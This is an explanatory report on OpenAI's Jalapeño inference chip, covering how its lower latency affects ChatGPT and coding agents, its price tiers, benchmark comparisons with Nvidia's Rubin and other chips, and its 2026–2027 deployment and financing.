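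## What would lower latency change for ChatGPT and agents?

Lower latency would help agents more than it would help people reading answers in ChatGPT. An agent waits for the model at every step, so saving a few seconds per call can add up to minutes. But agents also wait for tools, and a faster chip doesn't shorten that wait. Jalapeño's 3.6-fold latency lead on DeepSeek R1 would shrink to about 1.65-fold if the agent spent five seconds waiting for tools after each call.

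### Forty calls in a row

An agent can't choose its next action before it has the result of the last one, so the delays add up.

*TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) covers about 4,300 recorded sessions in which 43 developers used the coding agents Claude Code and Codex. The agents called the model 8.8 times per user request on average, and about one request in ten took 20 calls or more, so a task with 40 calls is long but not extreme.

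At the lowest latencies in OpenAI's test, one call to DeepSeek R1 takes 1.65 seconds on Jalapeño and 5.99 on the GB300. A chat user waiting for a single call saves 4.3 seconds. An agent that makes 40 calls in a row waits 66 seconds on Jalapeño and 240 on the GB300, a difference of almost three minutes.

If a tool runs for five seconds after each call, the totals rise to 266 and 440 seconds. The agent still saves almost three minutes, but it finishes only 1.65 times as fast. This follows from Amdahl's law, which also determines how much a whole model speeds up when its kernels get faster.

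If waiting for the model takes a share *f* of the original time and the model becomes *s* times as fast, the task runs 1 ÷ (1 − *f* + *f* ÷ *s*) times as fast. In the example, *f* is 55% and *s* is 3.6. Even a model that answered instantly would make this task only 2.2 times as fast, because the tools would still take 200 seconds.

### Time in the model and time in tools

Measurements of *f* vary widely. In *Agentic AI Workload Characterization* (2026), Yuan, Nayak and colleagues ran Claude Code with two small open models on five sets of tasks. The model took 71 to 98% of the time, with the lowest shares on tasks that needed many web searches. *AgentCgroup* (2026) puts the model's share of the time on coding tasks at only 40 to 45%. In Zhu and colleagues' recordings of everyday work, it was 41%.

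| Workload | Time spent in the model | Speedup with a model 3.6 times as fast | Limit with an instant model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yuan and colleagues, highest share | 98% | 3.4× | 50× |
| Yuan and colleagues, lowest share | 71% | 2.1× | 3.4× |
| The 40-call example | 55% | 1.65× | 2.2× |
| *AgentCgroup* | 40–45% | 1.4–1.5× | 1.7–1.8× |
| Zhu and colleagues, all requests together | 41% | 1.4× | 1.7× |

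The studies' results differ partly because they count different things. *AgentCgroup* includes startup time for the agent and its isolated software environment, which took 31 to 48% of the total. Without startup time, the model's share rises to about 65 to 80%. *AgentLens* (2026) also found that waiting for the model was the longest phase in every agent framework it covered, although tool time varied a lot.

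The low share in Zhu and colleagues' data comes from a few very slow tools. Calls longer than a minute made up 4% of tool calls but 85% of tool time. The median step spent 4.9 seconds in the model and 0.1 seconds in tools, and a step with those times would run 3.4 times as fast. Most steps would therefore speed up nearly as much as the model does, but a long test run would take as long as before.

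Decode is only part of the time an agent spends in the model. Zhu and colleagues estimate that a Codex step waits 3.1 seconds for its first token, which probably includes queueing and network delays. The median step then produces 184 tokens, which takes about 3.0 seconds at the 61 tokens per second they measured. At the 700 tokens per second that Jalapeño reached on DeepSeek R1, those tokens would take 0.3 seconds. If the initial wait stayed the same, decoding more than 11 times as fast would shorten the step from 6.1 seconds to 3.4, making it only 1.8 times as fast.

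Developers can also speed up agents without new chips by using models that need fewer steps. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra takes about 40 minutes per task on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, while GPT-5.6 Sol takes about 75. That is a larger gain than Jalapeño's in the 40-call example. Hidden reasoning can also help, even though it adds tokens. On one set of data-analysis tasks, Yuan and colleagues found that Google's Gemma model averaged 18 turns with reasoning and 109 without it, largely because the version without reasoning kept repeating failed edits.

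### What a ChatGPT user would notice

People read roughly 240 words per minute, or about five tokens per second. The coding services in Zhu and colleagues' recordings already delivered a median of 34 to 47 tokens per second, including the wait for the first token. On DeepSeek R1, the GB300's top speed of 169 tokens per second is about 30 times reading speed, and Jalapeño's top speed is about 130 times. A 1,000-token answer takes around three minutes to read, so someone who starts at the top would hardly notice whether the last line appeared after two seconds or six.

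Speed still matters when users have to wait for tokens they don't read. A reasoning model might write 3,000 hidden tokens before its visible answer. At the speeds in OpenAI's test, that takes 4.3 seconds on Jalapeño and 17.7 seconds on the GB300. When Yuan and colleagues turned on hidden reasoning, it made up 29 to 68% of the output. Much of the rest was instructions to tools, which users also rarely read.

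Code is similar, because a programmer often wants to run the finished program before reading it closely. In a voice conversation, the critical delay is the silence before the first words. If a model generates 200 tokens of reasoning and 20 for its opening phrase, decoding takes 0.3 seconds on Jalapeño and 1.3 seconds on the GB300, which is long enough to feel awkward.

OpenAI's *Stay updated on Ultrafast mode* lists voice, customer support, developer agents and security response among the uses for the company's fastest service. OpenAI reports that its engineers now use this mode by default to investigate technical incidents, where a problem can get worse while they wait. It expects research staff who used to run experiments overnight to fit several rounds into one workday.

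Faster answers shorten a session less when most of it is spent waiting for the user. In Zhu and colleagues' recordings, the gaps before the user's next message took up 92% of total session time. Many were probably breaks or other work, but the gaps still made up 64% when each was capped at an hour.

### Why faster modes cost more

Providers charge more for speed because it relies on small batches, which waste capacity. The table shows the tiers for GPT-6.1 Sol, with prices from OpenAI's *Flagship models* and speeds mostly from ifeng's *OpenAI开发者工具升级* (2026).

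| Tier | Price per million output tokens | Price relative to Standard | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batch | $5 | 0.5× | For work that can wait |
| Standard | $10 | 1× | About 38 tokens/s in Codex, implied by the Ultrafast figures |
| Fast | $20 | 2× | Up to 2.5× Standard on the older GPT-5.6 Sol |
| Ultrafast | $60 | 6× | Up to 8× Standard in Codex (300 tokens/s), up to 6× in the API |

The Fast figure comes from OpenAI's *Fast mode for API Customers*. For the larger GPT-6.2 Astra, a million output tokens cost $40 in Standard mode and $80 in Fast mode. Ultrafast costs $120 until the end of February 2027 and $240 after that. On some models, background requests cost 30% less than Standard if the customer is willing to wait up to two hours, and 40% less for up to eight hours.

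Whether speed is worth the price depends on how much the user's waiting time is worth. In Zhu and colleagues' data, the average request cost about $1.01 at list prices and took 1.7 minutes of model time. The next table applies OpenAI's price ratios to that request. It assumes that all the model time shrinks by the stated factor and that the user does nothing else while waiting.

| Option | Price | Speed | Extra cost | Time saved | Cost per hour saved |
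|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 2× | 2.5× | $1.01 | 1.0 min | $59 |
| Ultrafast, promotional price | 3× | 6× | $2.02 | 1.4 min | $86 |
| Ultrafast, full price | 6× | 6× | $5.05 | 1.4 min | $214 |
| Ultrafast, if it cost the same as Fast | 2× | 6× | $1.01 | 1.4 min | $43 |

Ultrafast is worth its full price during an outage that costs a company thousands of dollars per hour, but not for most routine programming. It would be worthwhile for many professionals if it cost the same as Fast.

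### Would Jalapeño make the fast tiers cheaper?

The last row of the table corresponds to OpenAI's claim in August that Jalapeño can run "ultra-fast mode" as efficiently as existing hardware runs fast mode, and fast mode as efficiently as existing hardware runs "batched mode". OpenAI says batched mode also becomes more efficient. If prices followed efficiency exactly, Ultrafast output from GPT-6.1 Sol would fall from $60 per million tokens to $20. Fast output would fall from $20 to $5 if "batched" refers to the Batch tier, or to $10 if it means ordinary service with large batches. OpenAI hasn't promised such cuts and has little reason to make them while demand exceeds its capacity.

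The benchmark partly supports the claim about fast mode. On DeepSeek R1, Jalapeño slightly exceeds the GB300's peak throughput per kilowatt while serving each user at the GB300's top speed. But when it matches the Nvidia system's top speed on the other two models, it reaches only 57% of the GB300's peak on Kimi K2.5 and 51% of the GB200's on GPT-OSS 120B. The runs also didn't use speculative decoding, which makes Nvidia's chips much more efficient at high speeds.

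In an interview summarized in Xu Chao's *OpenAI高管预判*, Tibo Sottiaux, who leads OpenAI's Codex, predicted that speeds like Ultrafast's would be close to the default within one to two years. He did not tie that forecast to Jalapeño. He also said that ordinary inference had become about 60% faster in the previous three months, before Jalapeño was deployed. Customers may therefore find it hard to tell how much of any future speedup comes from the chip.

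### OpenAI's own models on the chip

The only published speed for one of OpenAI's proprietary models on Jalapeño comes from a laboratory demonstration. Shan and colleagues report that engineers ran Codex with an internal model nicknamed "Raiku" or "5.3 Codex Spark" at 1.2 milliseconds per token, or about 830 tokens per second. At that speed, generating the 214 output tokens of a median agent step would take about a quarter of a second.

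This is probably GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark, which OpenAI's *Speed* describes as a separate coding model that is fast but less capable. It ran at more than 1,000 tokens per second on Cerebras chips in February, according to *OpenAI sidesteps Nvidia with unusually fast coding model on plate-sized chips*. The demonstration shows that Jalapeño can run a real coding product at a similar speed. It doesn't establish which chip is faster, because Shan and colleagues don't give the prompt length or number of users, or say whether the run used speculative decoding.

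The demonstration also provides little evidence about larger models. OpenAI said Jalapeño's lead widens on its frontier models, which would matter more to most agent users, but it gave no figures. In its summary of an August talk by Ho, OpenAI (2026) describes the chip as already proven to make ChatGPT's responses faster and agents more responsive. The chip was still in the laboratory then, so the evidence came from tests and demonstrations rather than from customers' use of ChatGPT.

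### Long contexts, reused prompts and queues

The 8k/1k test differs from agent traffic in ways that could change the latency results. The median step in Zhu and colleagues' data had about 119,000 tokens of earlier context in the cache, 875 new prompt tokens and 214 output tokens. Its context was roughly 15 times as long as the benchmark's, and it had about a ninth as much new text to process.

On DeepSeek R1, the extra 111,000 tokens would add about 7.8 gigabytes to the KV cache that the chips reread for each output token. If eight Jalapeños split the reading evenly, each token would take about 4% longer. If each chip had to read the whole cache, each token would take 35% longer. The GB300 would slow down too, so in the worse case Jalapeño's lead in time between tokens would fall only from 4.1 times to about 3.5. This assumes the cache is already in the chips' memory.

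About 96% of prompt tokens in Zhu and colleagues' data came from the cache, but the share fell to 84% when a user had just sent a message, because systems often delete a cache while the user is reading or typing. Lost caches caused 3.8 times as much prefill as new text did. Unlike AgentX, OpenAI's test can't measure how well Jalapeño's software keeps or restores a cache.

OpenAI's lowest latencies also come from lightly loaded systems, while a busy service has to share its memory among many agents. When Yuan and colleagues raised the number of agents on a server with two Nvidia H100s from 15 to 25, the agents' contexts no longer fit in memory. The share of prompt tokens found in the cache fell from 99% to 19%, and each agent's output slowed from 30 tokens per second to 10. That threefold slowdown is nearly as large as Jalapeño's latency lead over the GB300. Jalapeño's larger memory should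 let it serve more agents before its memory fills up, but OpenAI hasn't published how many.

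## How does Jalapeño compare with Nvidia's Vera Rubin and other new chips?

In August, Jalapeño was ahead of Nvidia's Vera Rubin on output per megawatt and about level with it on output per dollar, according to Shan and colleagues. They used Rubin's first results, from July. Nvidia has since published much stronger Rubin results and OpenAI has published nothing newer, so the August ranking may no longer hold. Most other new inference chips have no comparable results yet.

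### Why Rubin is the closer rival

Rubin is the GPU generation after Blackwell, and Vera is the central processor paired with it. Shan and colleagues call the comparison with Blackwell "somewhat incomplete and unfair" because Jalapeño and Rubin both use HBM4, while Blackwell uses older memory. Rubin is also about the same age as Jalapeño, since Nvidia taped out the Rubin package in October 2025, a month before OpenAI taped out Jalapeño. The cloud company CoreWeave had a complete Rubin rack running in early June 2026. By late August, the first Rubin systems were reaching customers, while OpenAI had only engineering samples of Jalapeño.

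A Rubin package contains two compute dies, so the table gives its figures both ways.

| | Jalapeño (one die per package) | Rubin, per compute die | Rubin, per package |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four-bit arithmetic | 13.4 petaflops | 17.5 petaflops | 35 petaflops |
| HBM4 capacity | 232 GB | 144 GB | 288 GB |
| HBM4 bandwidth | 15.4 TB/s | about 9.8 TB/s | about 19.7 TB/s |
| Rated power | 700 W | 900–1,150 W | 1,800–2,300 W |
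| Arithmetic per rated watt | 19 teraflops | 15–19 teraflops | 15–19 teraflops |
| Bandwidth per rated watt | 22 GB/s | 9–11 GB/s | 9–11 GB/s |

Rubin's bandwidth here is an estimate based on the 9.6 gigabits per second that Shan and colleagues give for each data line, assuming eight memory stacks. It agrees with the figure from vLLM (2026), a widely used open-source serving project, which puts Rubin at about 2.4 times the GB200's 8 terabytes per second. *Vera Rubin NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72* (Ibarra, Shan and Nishball, July 2026) gave a higher figure, 2.8 times Blackwell Ultra's bandwidth.

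Jalapeño does 1.8 times as much arithmetic per rated watt as the GB300. It does at most about 1.25 times as much as Rubin, and no more than Rubin's 1,800-watt version. Its bandwidth per watt is 3.9 times the GB300's, but only 2 to 2.6 times Rubin's. On paper, Jalapeño should have little or no lead over Rubin when many users share the system, and a larger lead when each user gets very fast answers.

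### The August comparison

CoreWeave ran the Rubin tests and published the results with Nvidia. The tests cover DeepSeek R1 with the 8k/1k shape, which OpenAI also tested, but the conditions differed in other ways.

| | Jalapeño | Rubin |
|---|---|---|
| Who ran the test | OpenAI, with SemiAnalysis watching | CoreWeave, without verification by SemiAnalysis |
| Hardware | First version of the chip (A0) | Engineering-sample rack, with no network to other racks |
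| Speculative decoding | No | Yes |
| Separate pools for prefill and decode | No | Yes |

Shan and colleagues report that Jalapeño produced more output tokens per megawatt even so. They don't say by how much or at which speeds.

A rough comparison of published figures suggests that Jalapeño and Rubin would produce about the same output per megawatt at 169 tokens per second per user. CoreWeave's product page lists 80,000 output tokens per second per megawatt for the GB200 at 150 tokens per second per user, and CoreWeave measured about ten times as much for Rubin, or 800,000. At 169 tokens per second per user, OpenAI's data imply about 950 output tokens per second for each Jalapeño. If each chip needs about 1.41 kilowatts of site power, as estimated earlier from the rack figures, that comes to about 680,000 per megawatt. Rubin's figure would also be below 800,000 at that speed, because its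 throughput falls as the speed per user rises.

Jalapeño probably has a clear lead over Rubin at higher speeds. Ibarra and colleagues put Rubin at 96,446 output tokens per second per megawatt at 300 tokens per second per user, and 70,703 at 350. Jalapeño can reach 700 tokens per second per user without speculative decoding.

Rubin may be ahead of Jalapeño at low speeds. Ibarra and colleagues found that Rubin delivered nearly twice the GB300's throughput per megawatt at up to 100 tokens per second per user, and about four times as much at around 200. When only the GB300 used speculative decoding, Jalapeño delivered 1.5 times the GB300's peak throughput per watt of rated chip power. That ratio would fall to about 1.1 if the power for the rest of the racks were included. These ratios come from different tests, so they can't establish which chip is ahead, but they make it doubtful that Jalapeño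 beat Rubin at every speed.

Both systems had room to improve. The GB200's performance rose substantially in the months after it first ran, and CoreWeave expects the same of Rubin. Rubin can run kernels written for Blackwell, which gets models working quickly, but engineers have to rewrite those kernels to reach full speed. The July tests also didn't use some of Rubin's new features. One stores each weight as a three-bit index into a small table of values, which takes about 3.1 bits per weight instead of 4.25, so the chip reads less data for each token. Another skips half of the attention scores, but Nvidia hasn't published data on how this affects accuracy.

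Jalapeño's next revision should also be more efficient. Shan and colleagues think OpenAI's software has progressed faster than Nvidia's. They base this partly on the fact that Nvidia had not let them benchmark Rubin themselves, which is weak evidence because a company can have commercial reasons to withhold early results.

DeepSeek R1 may also have been a poor test of Rubin. Ibarra and colleagues argue that Rubin's larger and faster memory helps most with long agent sessions and with models that have several trillion weights.

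### Output per dollar

The cost comparison uses total cost of ownership, which spreads the purchase price over the system's life and adds electricity and data-center costs. Ibarra and colleagues estimate $3.57 per hour for each Rubin GPU, $2.36 for a GB300 and $1.84 for a GB200. These are costs to an operator that owns the hardware, not rental prices. Dividing by hourly output gives the cost per token:

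cost per million output tokens = cost per GPU-hour ÷ millions of output tokens per GPU-hour

Rubin's output costs $4.18 per million tokens at its fastest service, 350 tokens per second per user, which implies about 237 tokens per second and 3.4 kilowatts of site power per GPU. The same method gives roughly $0.37 at 150 tokens per second per user, so the fastest service costs about 11 times as much to provide.

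Shan and colleagues found that Jalapeño and Rubin produced almost the same number of output tokens per dollar. OpenAI saves money because Broadcom's profit margins, though still high, are lower than Nvidia's. But if Jalapeño produces more tokens per megawatt and only about as many per dollar, a megawatt of Jalapeños must cost more to own and run than a megawatt of Rubins. That extra cost may be easier to justify for a company short of power than for one short of money.

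### How much could speculative decoding add?

Shan and colleagues expect Jalapeño to become even cheaper per token once speculative decoding brings its usual three- to fivefold saving.

On the slide that ServeTheHome describes, the draft model proposes seven tokens per pass. If the large model accepts each with a probability of 80%, a pass yields 4.2 tokens on average. If each draft turn takes 5% as long as a pass, the seven turns add 35% to the time, and decode becomes 3.1 times as fast. A threefold speedup is therefore plausible for decode with few users, but a fivefold speedup would require an acceptance rate of about 95%, which would take an unusually good draft model. Prefill limits the effect further. Even if decode became five times as fast, a complete answer on DeepSeek R1 would take about 0.6 seconds instead of 1.65, a speedup of 2.8 times.

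A large cost reduction is harder to achieve because Jalapeño already keeps much of its peak throughput at high speeds. On DeepSeek R1, it reaches 62% of its peak at 169 tokens per second per user. Speculative decoding raised the GB300's peak throughput by about 11%. If it did the same for Jalapeño, throughput at that speed could rise to at most 1.8 times its current level (1.11 ÷ 0.62). The same calculation gives limits of 3.0 times for Kimi K2.5 at 182 tokens per second per user and 4.1 times for GPT-OSS 120B at 535.

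Savings of three to five times are thus possible for very fast service but unlikely for ordinary traffic. Jalapeño may gain less than the GB300 at peak because it reaches its compute limit at smaller batches, leaving less spare capacity for checking drafts. A badly matched draft method can also slow a system down. *MTP Speculative Decoding Actually Works on MoE*, a hobbyist's test on a consumer graphics card, found a 47% speedup on one model and a 42% slowdown on another.

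### Rubin's results since July

Nvidia and its partners have published several more results for Rubin, mostly on agent traffic.

| Published | Test | Rubin's lead |
|---|---|---|
| July | DeepSeek R1, 8k/1k | About 2 to 4 times the GB300 per megawatt at most speeds |
| August | AgentX, DeepSeek V4 Pro, 160 tokens/s per user | Up to 30 times the GB300 per megawatt |
| October | AgentX, using vLLM | 7.8 times the GB200 per GPU |
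| November | MLPerf Endpoints, Kimi K3, at least 50 tokens/s per user | 11 times the GB300 per kilowatt |

The August figure comes from Nvidia's own tests, which SemiAnalysis had not yet reviewed. *Up to 30x More Work Per Watt* (Koparkar, 2026), written for Nvidia, also claims a 35-fold reduction in cost per token. Both ratios may depend heavily on the speed chosen, as OpenAI's ratio of 104 does. vLLM's October figure is per GPU. A Rubin GPU needs about 1.8 times as much site power as a GB200, so the lead per megawatt would be smaller, at about 4.3 times.

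The November result is the most informative because it comes with detailed measurements. MLPerf Endpoints, from the industry group MLCommons, sends coding and office tasks to a system and checks the answers as well as the speed. The median context in its longer sessions grows from about 30,000 tokens to about 200,000. NVIDIA (2026) reports these figures for Kimi K3:

| | Rubin | GB300 |
|---|---|---|
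| GPUs | 32 | 48 |
| Requests in progress | 1,024 | 48 |
| Tokens per second, whole system | 41,414 | 2,210 |
| Power | 100.9 kW | 60 kW |
| Tokens per second per kilowatt | 410 | 37 |
| Average speed per user, including the wait for the first token | 50.4 tokens/s | 56.2 tokens/s |
| Time to first token, 90th percentile | 4.7 s | 2.3 s |

Rubin's score is provisional, while MLCommons has verified the GB300's. The GB300 could handle only one request per GPU at this speed, so a lower speed requirement might narrow the gap. The power figures don't seem to favor Rubin, though, because they are based on 1,250 watts for each GB300, less than the chip's own rating, and 3,150 watts for each Rubin GPU.

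OpenAI has published no results for Jalapeño on Kimi K3 or on any agent test. To match Rubin's 410 tokens per second per kilowatt at 1.25 kilowatts per chip, each Jalapeño would have to produce about 510 tokens per second while giving every user about 50 tokens per second. That may be possible, since Jalapeño peaks at about 1,400 output tokens per second per chip on Kimi K2.5 with short requests. But Kimi K3 is nearly three times as large, and the agents' contexts are many times longer than the prompts in OpenAI's test.

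*The Iron(wood) Throne* (Shan, Ibarra and Quilici, November 2026) lists both Jalapeño and Rubin among the chips that InferenceX covers, but no public test appears to have compared the two on the same agent traffic. For now, the best-supported view is that Jalapeño leads for very fast answers to short requests, and that Rubin has much stronger evidence for large models and long sessions.

### Google, Amazon and AMD

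Among the other custom chips, Google's TPUv7 (Ironwood) has the most published results. In September, SemiAnalysis' *TPU Inference Externalization Full Steam Ahead* (2026) reported that it delivered up to 50% more performance per dollar than Nvidia's B200 and B300 on Qwen3.5, with eight-bit weights and no speculative decoding. *The Iron(wood) Throne* added agent tests. On Kimi K3, the TPU produced 1.15 to 2.5 times as many tokens per dollar as the GB200, B200, B300 and AMD's MI355X, and was competitive with the GB300. On GLM-5.2, Nvidia's chips still did better with four-bit weights, which somewhat reduced accuracy.

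Shan and colleagues wrote in August that Jalapeño beat every Google chip they had been able to test, but they gave no ratio. Results on eight-bit models could be quite different, because Jalapeño does eight-bit arithmetic at a quarter of its four-bit speed.

Amazon's Trainium has no comparable figure. *The Iron(wood) Throne* says only that results for Trainium2 and Trainium3 will join InferenceX soon.

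*AMD and Rubin demand careful comparisons* (Peddie, 2026) reports that AMD's Helios rack uses the MI455X, a GPU with 432 gigabytes of HBM4. That is 1.9 times Jalapeño's capacity and 1.5 times Rubin's, so each package can hold more KV caches. AMD promised to submit the MI455X to InferenceX this year, but no result seems to be available for comparison with Jalapeño. AMD based its own performance figures on GPT-OSS 120B, which Ibarra and colleagues consider out of date.

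### Cerebras and Groq

Like Groq, Cerebras keeps a model's weights in memory on the processor, and it makes each processor from an entire silicon wafer. According to SemiAnalysis, Cerebras's CS-3 system has 21 petabytes per second of memory bandwidth, nearly 1,400 times Jalapeño's, but only 44 gigabytes of capacity. DeepSeek R1's weights take up about 356 gigabytes in MXFP4, so holding them would take at least nine CS-3 systems but only two Jalapeños.

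The two speeds for a small coding model in the previous section are the closest thing to a direct comparison with Jalapeño, but they don't show how many users either system could serve per kilowatt.

Nvidia's Groq 3 LPX has no comparable standalone figure because Nvidia presents it for use alongside Rubin. Tech Jacks Solutions' *NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72 Launches* reports, without independent verification, Nvidia's claim that the two together deliver 35 times the GB200's throughput per megawatt.

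On 1 December, Nvidia and Cerebras announced a multiyear collaboration that divides the work the same way, with GB300s handling prefill and CS-3s handling decode, as Voltgrid News' *Cerebras-NVIDIA Collaboration* (2026) reports. They have named no customers and published no benchmarks or power figures, so we can't yet tell whether the combination would beat a single kind of chip such as Jalapeño.

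## When will Jalapeño be deployed, and what will it change for OpenAI?

OpenAI plans to install a limited number of Jalapeño systems by the end of 2026 and many more in 2027, mostly late in the year. As of early December, neither OpenAI nor Broadcom appears to have announced a first deployment. The chip won't replace Nvidia's, because OpenAI still needs other hardware to train its models and wants more computing for inference than Jalapeño can supply. It could lower OpenAI's cost per token, though probably by less than Broadcom suggests, and it strengthens OpenAI's position in negotiations with suppliers.

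### The schedule

When OpenAI unveiled the chip in June, it aimed to start deploying it by the end of the year. Hock Tan, Broadcom's chief executive, said the first sites would be with Microsoft and other partners. According to Axios' *OpenAI fires up "Jalapeño," its first homegrown AI chip*, OpenAI didn't expect large volumes until 2027. Shan and colleagues report that production will rise gradually over 2027, with most of the output at the end of the year.

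Broadcom gave investors its own figures on 2 September, which Statementdog's *博通 (AVGO) 2026 Q3 法說會逐字稿*, a transcript of the call, records in full.

| Date | Plan | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2026 | A limited number of systems | OpenAI |
| No date given | 100 MW | Shan and colleagues |
| 2027 | 1.3 GW | Broadcom |
| 2028 | More than 5 GW of Jalapeño and its successor | Broadcom |
| 2029 | 10 GW of custom chips in total | OpenAI |

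If the 2028 figure is all new capacity, as an analyst on the call assumed, OpenAI would have at least 6.3 gigawatts by the end of that year and would need up to 3.7 more in 2029.

Tan also said that Broadcom had shipped Jalapeño in the quarter that ended on 2 August. *Broadcom beats expectations as AI labs double down on custom chips* (Wheatley, 2026) quotes the forecast that shipments "will continue" in the next quarter. The shipments were probably engineering samples, because Tan spoke of "production shipments" for Google's and Meta's chips but not for Jalapeño, and Shan and colleagues had written a week earlier that OpenAI would have only samples for some time. Broadcom doesn't appear to have published its results for the quarter that ended on 1 November yet, so the September call is its most recent statement to investors.

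The plan for 2027 is ambitious. Under the assumptions used earlier for the 100-megawatt site, 1.3 gigawatts would take about 7,300 two-rack systems, or roughly 940,000 chips. If most of them ship at the end of the year, many won't be running until 2028.

Tan acknowledged that Broadcom's customers might not install their chips on time. The customer plans he described add up to about 30 gigawatts over fiscal 2027 and 2028. CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results* quotes him as highly confident that Broadcom will ship $350 billion of AI semiconductors in those two years, but not that all 30 gigawatts will be in service by then.

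### From laboratory samples to service

A chip that runs well in the lab still has to pass production qualification. Engineers typically run many chips at high temperature and voltage to provoke early failures, and check that chips from different wafers behave alike. Neither company appears to have disclosed how far Jalapeño is through this process.

OpenAI is also unlikely to deploy A0, the version it benchmarked, in large numbers. A0's more efficient successor, B0, was still in the factory in August. A0 took about six months to go from tape-out to the laboratory, so a serious fault in B0 could delay the 2027 plan by months.

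Supply is another limit. Tan named three scarce inputs: wafers made with the most advanced processes, HBM, and substrates (the layered boards that connect a package's chips to the circuit board). At six stacks per package, 940,000 Jalapeños need about 5.6 million stacks of HBM4, which Shan and colleagues think Samsung supplies. Nvidia and AMD need the same kind of memory for their newest chips. Broadcom will open its own substrate plant in Singapore in fiscal 2027, which should relieve part of the shortage.

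Broadcom says it has secured enough supply to double its AI revenue in fiscal 2027, though its customers want more. OpenAI shares that supply with Anthropic, which plans to deploy 5 gigawatts of Google's TPUs in 2027, almost four times as much as OpenAI plans for Jalapeño. Broadcom expects Anthropic to be its largest customer for custom AI chips that year.

OpenAI is also collecting reliability data with data-center partners through January, according to Shan and colleagues. Even if each chip failed only once every five years on average, a 100-megawatt site with 72,000 chips would lose about 39 a day. When a model is split across 32 chips, one failure can stop all of them, so the operator needs spare chips and software that quickly moves the work. OpenAI has built some redundancy into each tray. Any systems it installs in December will probably serve partly as a test, since the data collection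 will still be under way.

Deployment also depends on data-center shells, the buildings that house the racks, which must have power and cooling before the racks arrive. CRN reports that late shells can delay deployment, as can shortages of memory that Broadcom doesn't supply, presumably the ordinary memory in host computers. OpenAI is working with neoclouds, companies that specialize in renting out AI computing, and is trying to shorten the time between a rack's delivery and its first use.

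### Who pays for the first phase?

Gardizy first reported the financing dispute in The Information's *OpenAI’s AI Chip Deal With Broadcom Hits $18 Billion Financing Snag*, probably published on Thursday, 7 May 2026. Stocktwits' *AVGO Stock Drops After Financing Deal With OpenAI For Custom Chips* describes a 3% fall in Broadcom's shares that day. The Information discussed the story on its own program on 8 May, in the episode *OpenAI’s Broadcom Chip Deal Hits $18B Financing Snag, Microsoft Cuts Copilot Bloat* (2026).

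The first phase covers 1.3 gigawatts, the same amount Broadcom now plans for 2027, and would cost around $18 billion. OpenAI wanted Broadcom to finance it. According to the passages quoted in Newsquawk's *OpenAI’s AI chip deal with Broadcom (AVGO) hits USD 18bln financing snag*, an OpenAI executive told colleagues in a memo that Broadcom would do so only if Microsoft agreed to buy about 40% of the chips. Microsoft would install them in its data centers and rent them back to OpenAI. Microsoft's share would be about 520 megawatts and $7.2 billion.

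Broadcom wanted a creditworthy buyer. Jalapeño is also poor collateral. A lender that repossesses Nvidia GPUs can sell or rent them to thousands of companies. Only OpenAI uses Jalapeño, and the chip runs on OpenAI's private software, so it might be worth very little to a lender if OpenAI couldn't pay.

The Decoder's *Broadcom reportedly won't build OpenAI's custom chip unless Microsoft buys 40 percent* identifies the executive as Sachin Katti, who leads OpenAI's computing strategy. Katti called the dependence on Microsoft "financially unattractive" but said the arrangement would apply only to the first chip. The headline overstates the condition, which reportedly concerned financing the chips, not building them.

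Microsoft had not agreed when the story appeared, and no later report seems to settle whether it did. Tan's June statement suggests that Microsoft will house some of the first systems, but Microsoft could house them without buying 40% of the chips.

In June, Broadcom found another way to raise money. It set up a financing platform with the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone to support more than 20 gigawatts for OpenAI and Anthropic by the end of 2028. Outside investors provide the money, and Broadcom may guarantee part of the equipment's residual value, or what it will be worth later. Broadcom's finance chief calls the risk low, but the first deal alone was $35 billion for one gigawatt of Anthropic's TPUs, and an analyst on the September call put Broadcom's maximum exposure on it at about $29 billion.

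财联社's *博通为OpenAI定制芯片研发寻求逾500亿美元融资* (2026) reports that in October Broadcom was seeking more than $50 billion in financing for the OpenAI chips and that talks were at an early stage. Brady (2026), in *The AI race may be decided by financing—not just better chips*, puts the debt at around $30 billion. The larger figure may include funding other than debt.

Both figures are well above the $18 billion reported in May, perhaps because the newer deal covers more than the chips. At Anthropic's $35 billion per gigawatt, the first 1.3 gigawatts of Jalapeño would cost about $46 billion. Brady puts OpenAI's annualized revenue at just under $50 billion at the end of September, so this would be a heavy commitment. If the talks fail or drag on, the 2027 schedule is likely to slip even if the chip works.

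### How much of OpenAI's computing will it provide?

OpenAI and Broadcom agreed in October 2025 to deploy 10 gigawatts of custom chips. OpenAI has also made large agreements with three other chip suppliers.

| Supplier | Size of agreement or commitment | 100 MW as a share of it |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | About 12 GW, existing and planned | 0.8% |
| Broadcom | 10 GW | 1% |
| AMD | 6 GW | 1.7% |
| Cerebras | 0.75 GW | 13% |
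| Total | 28.75 GW | 0.3% |

The total is only a rough guide, since the agreements cover different years and Nvidia's figure includes equipment already in use. Still, Jalapeño's next goal, 1.3 gigawatts in 2027, would be less than 5% of the total even if fully met. The custom chips would become a major part of OpenAI's supply only if the company completed most of the 10 gigawatts, which is about a third of the total.

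Jalapeño will also compete with AMD's Helios racks for space in OpenAI's data centers. AMD expects OpenAI to start using Helios in the second half of 2026 and to add racks faster throughout 2027. By July, OpenAI's engineers had already worked with Helios systems for several months.

The agreements also give OpenAI different incentives. Fortune (2025) reported that the Broadcom deal includes no investment or stock, unlike those with Nvidia and AMD. According to Brady, warrants let OpenAI and Meta buy as many as 320 million AMD shares for one cent each, so OpenAI can profit if AMD does well.

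### Why OpenAI will keep buying Nvidia chips

Jalapeño does not train models. Training also requires working backward through the model to calculate how each weight should change, and it usually needs more precise numbers than inference does. Jalapeño is much slower with eight-bit numbers than with four-bit ones, so it would lose much of its advantage in training even if OpenAI wrote the software for it. Richard Ho, OpenAI's hardware chief, has said the company is considering training for its custom chips, but Axios reported in June that Nvidia remained a key partner for training.

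OpenAI will also keep many GPUs for inference. TechInsights points out that business customers often build products around a particular model and expect it to stay available for a long time. OpenAI can leave those models on their current hardware and use Jalapeño for new or very popular ones. Moving an old model would require new kernels and testing, and might save little if few people still used it.

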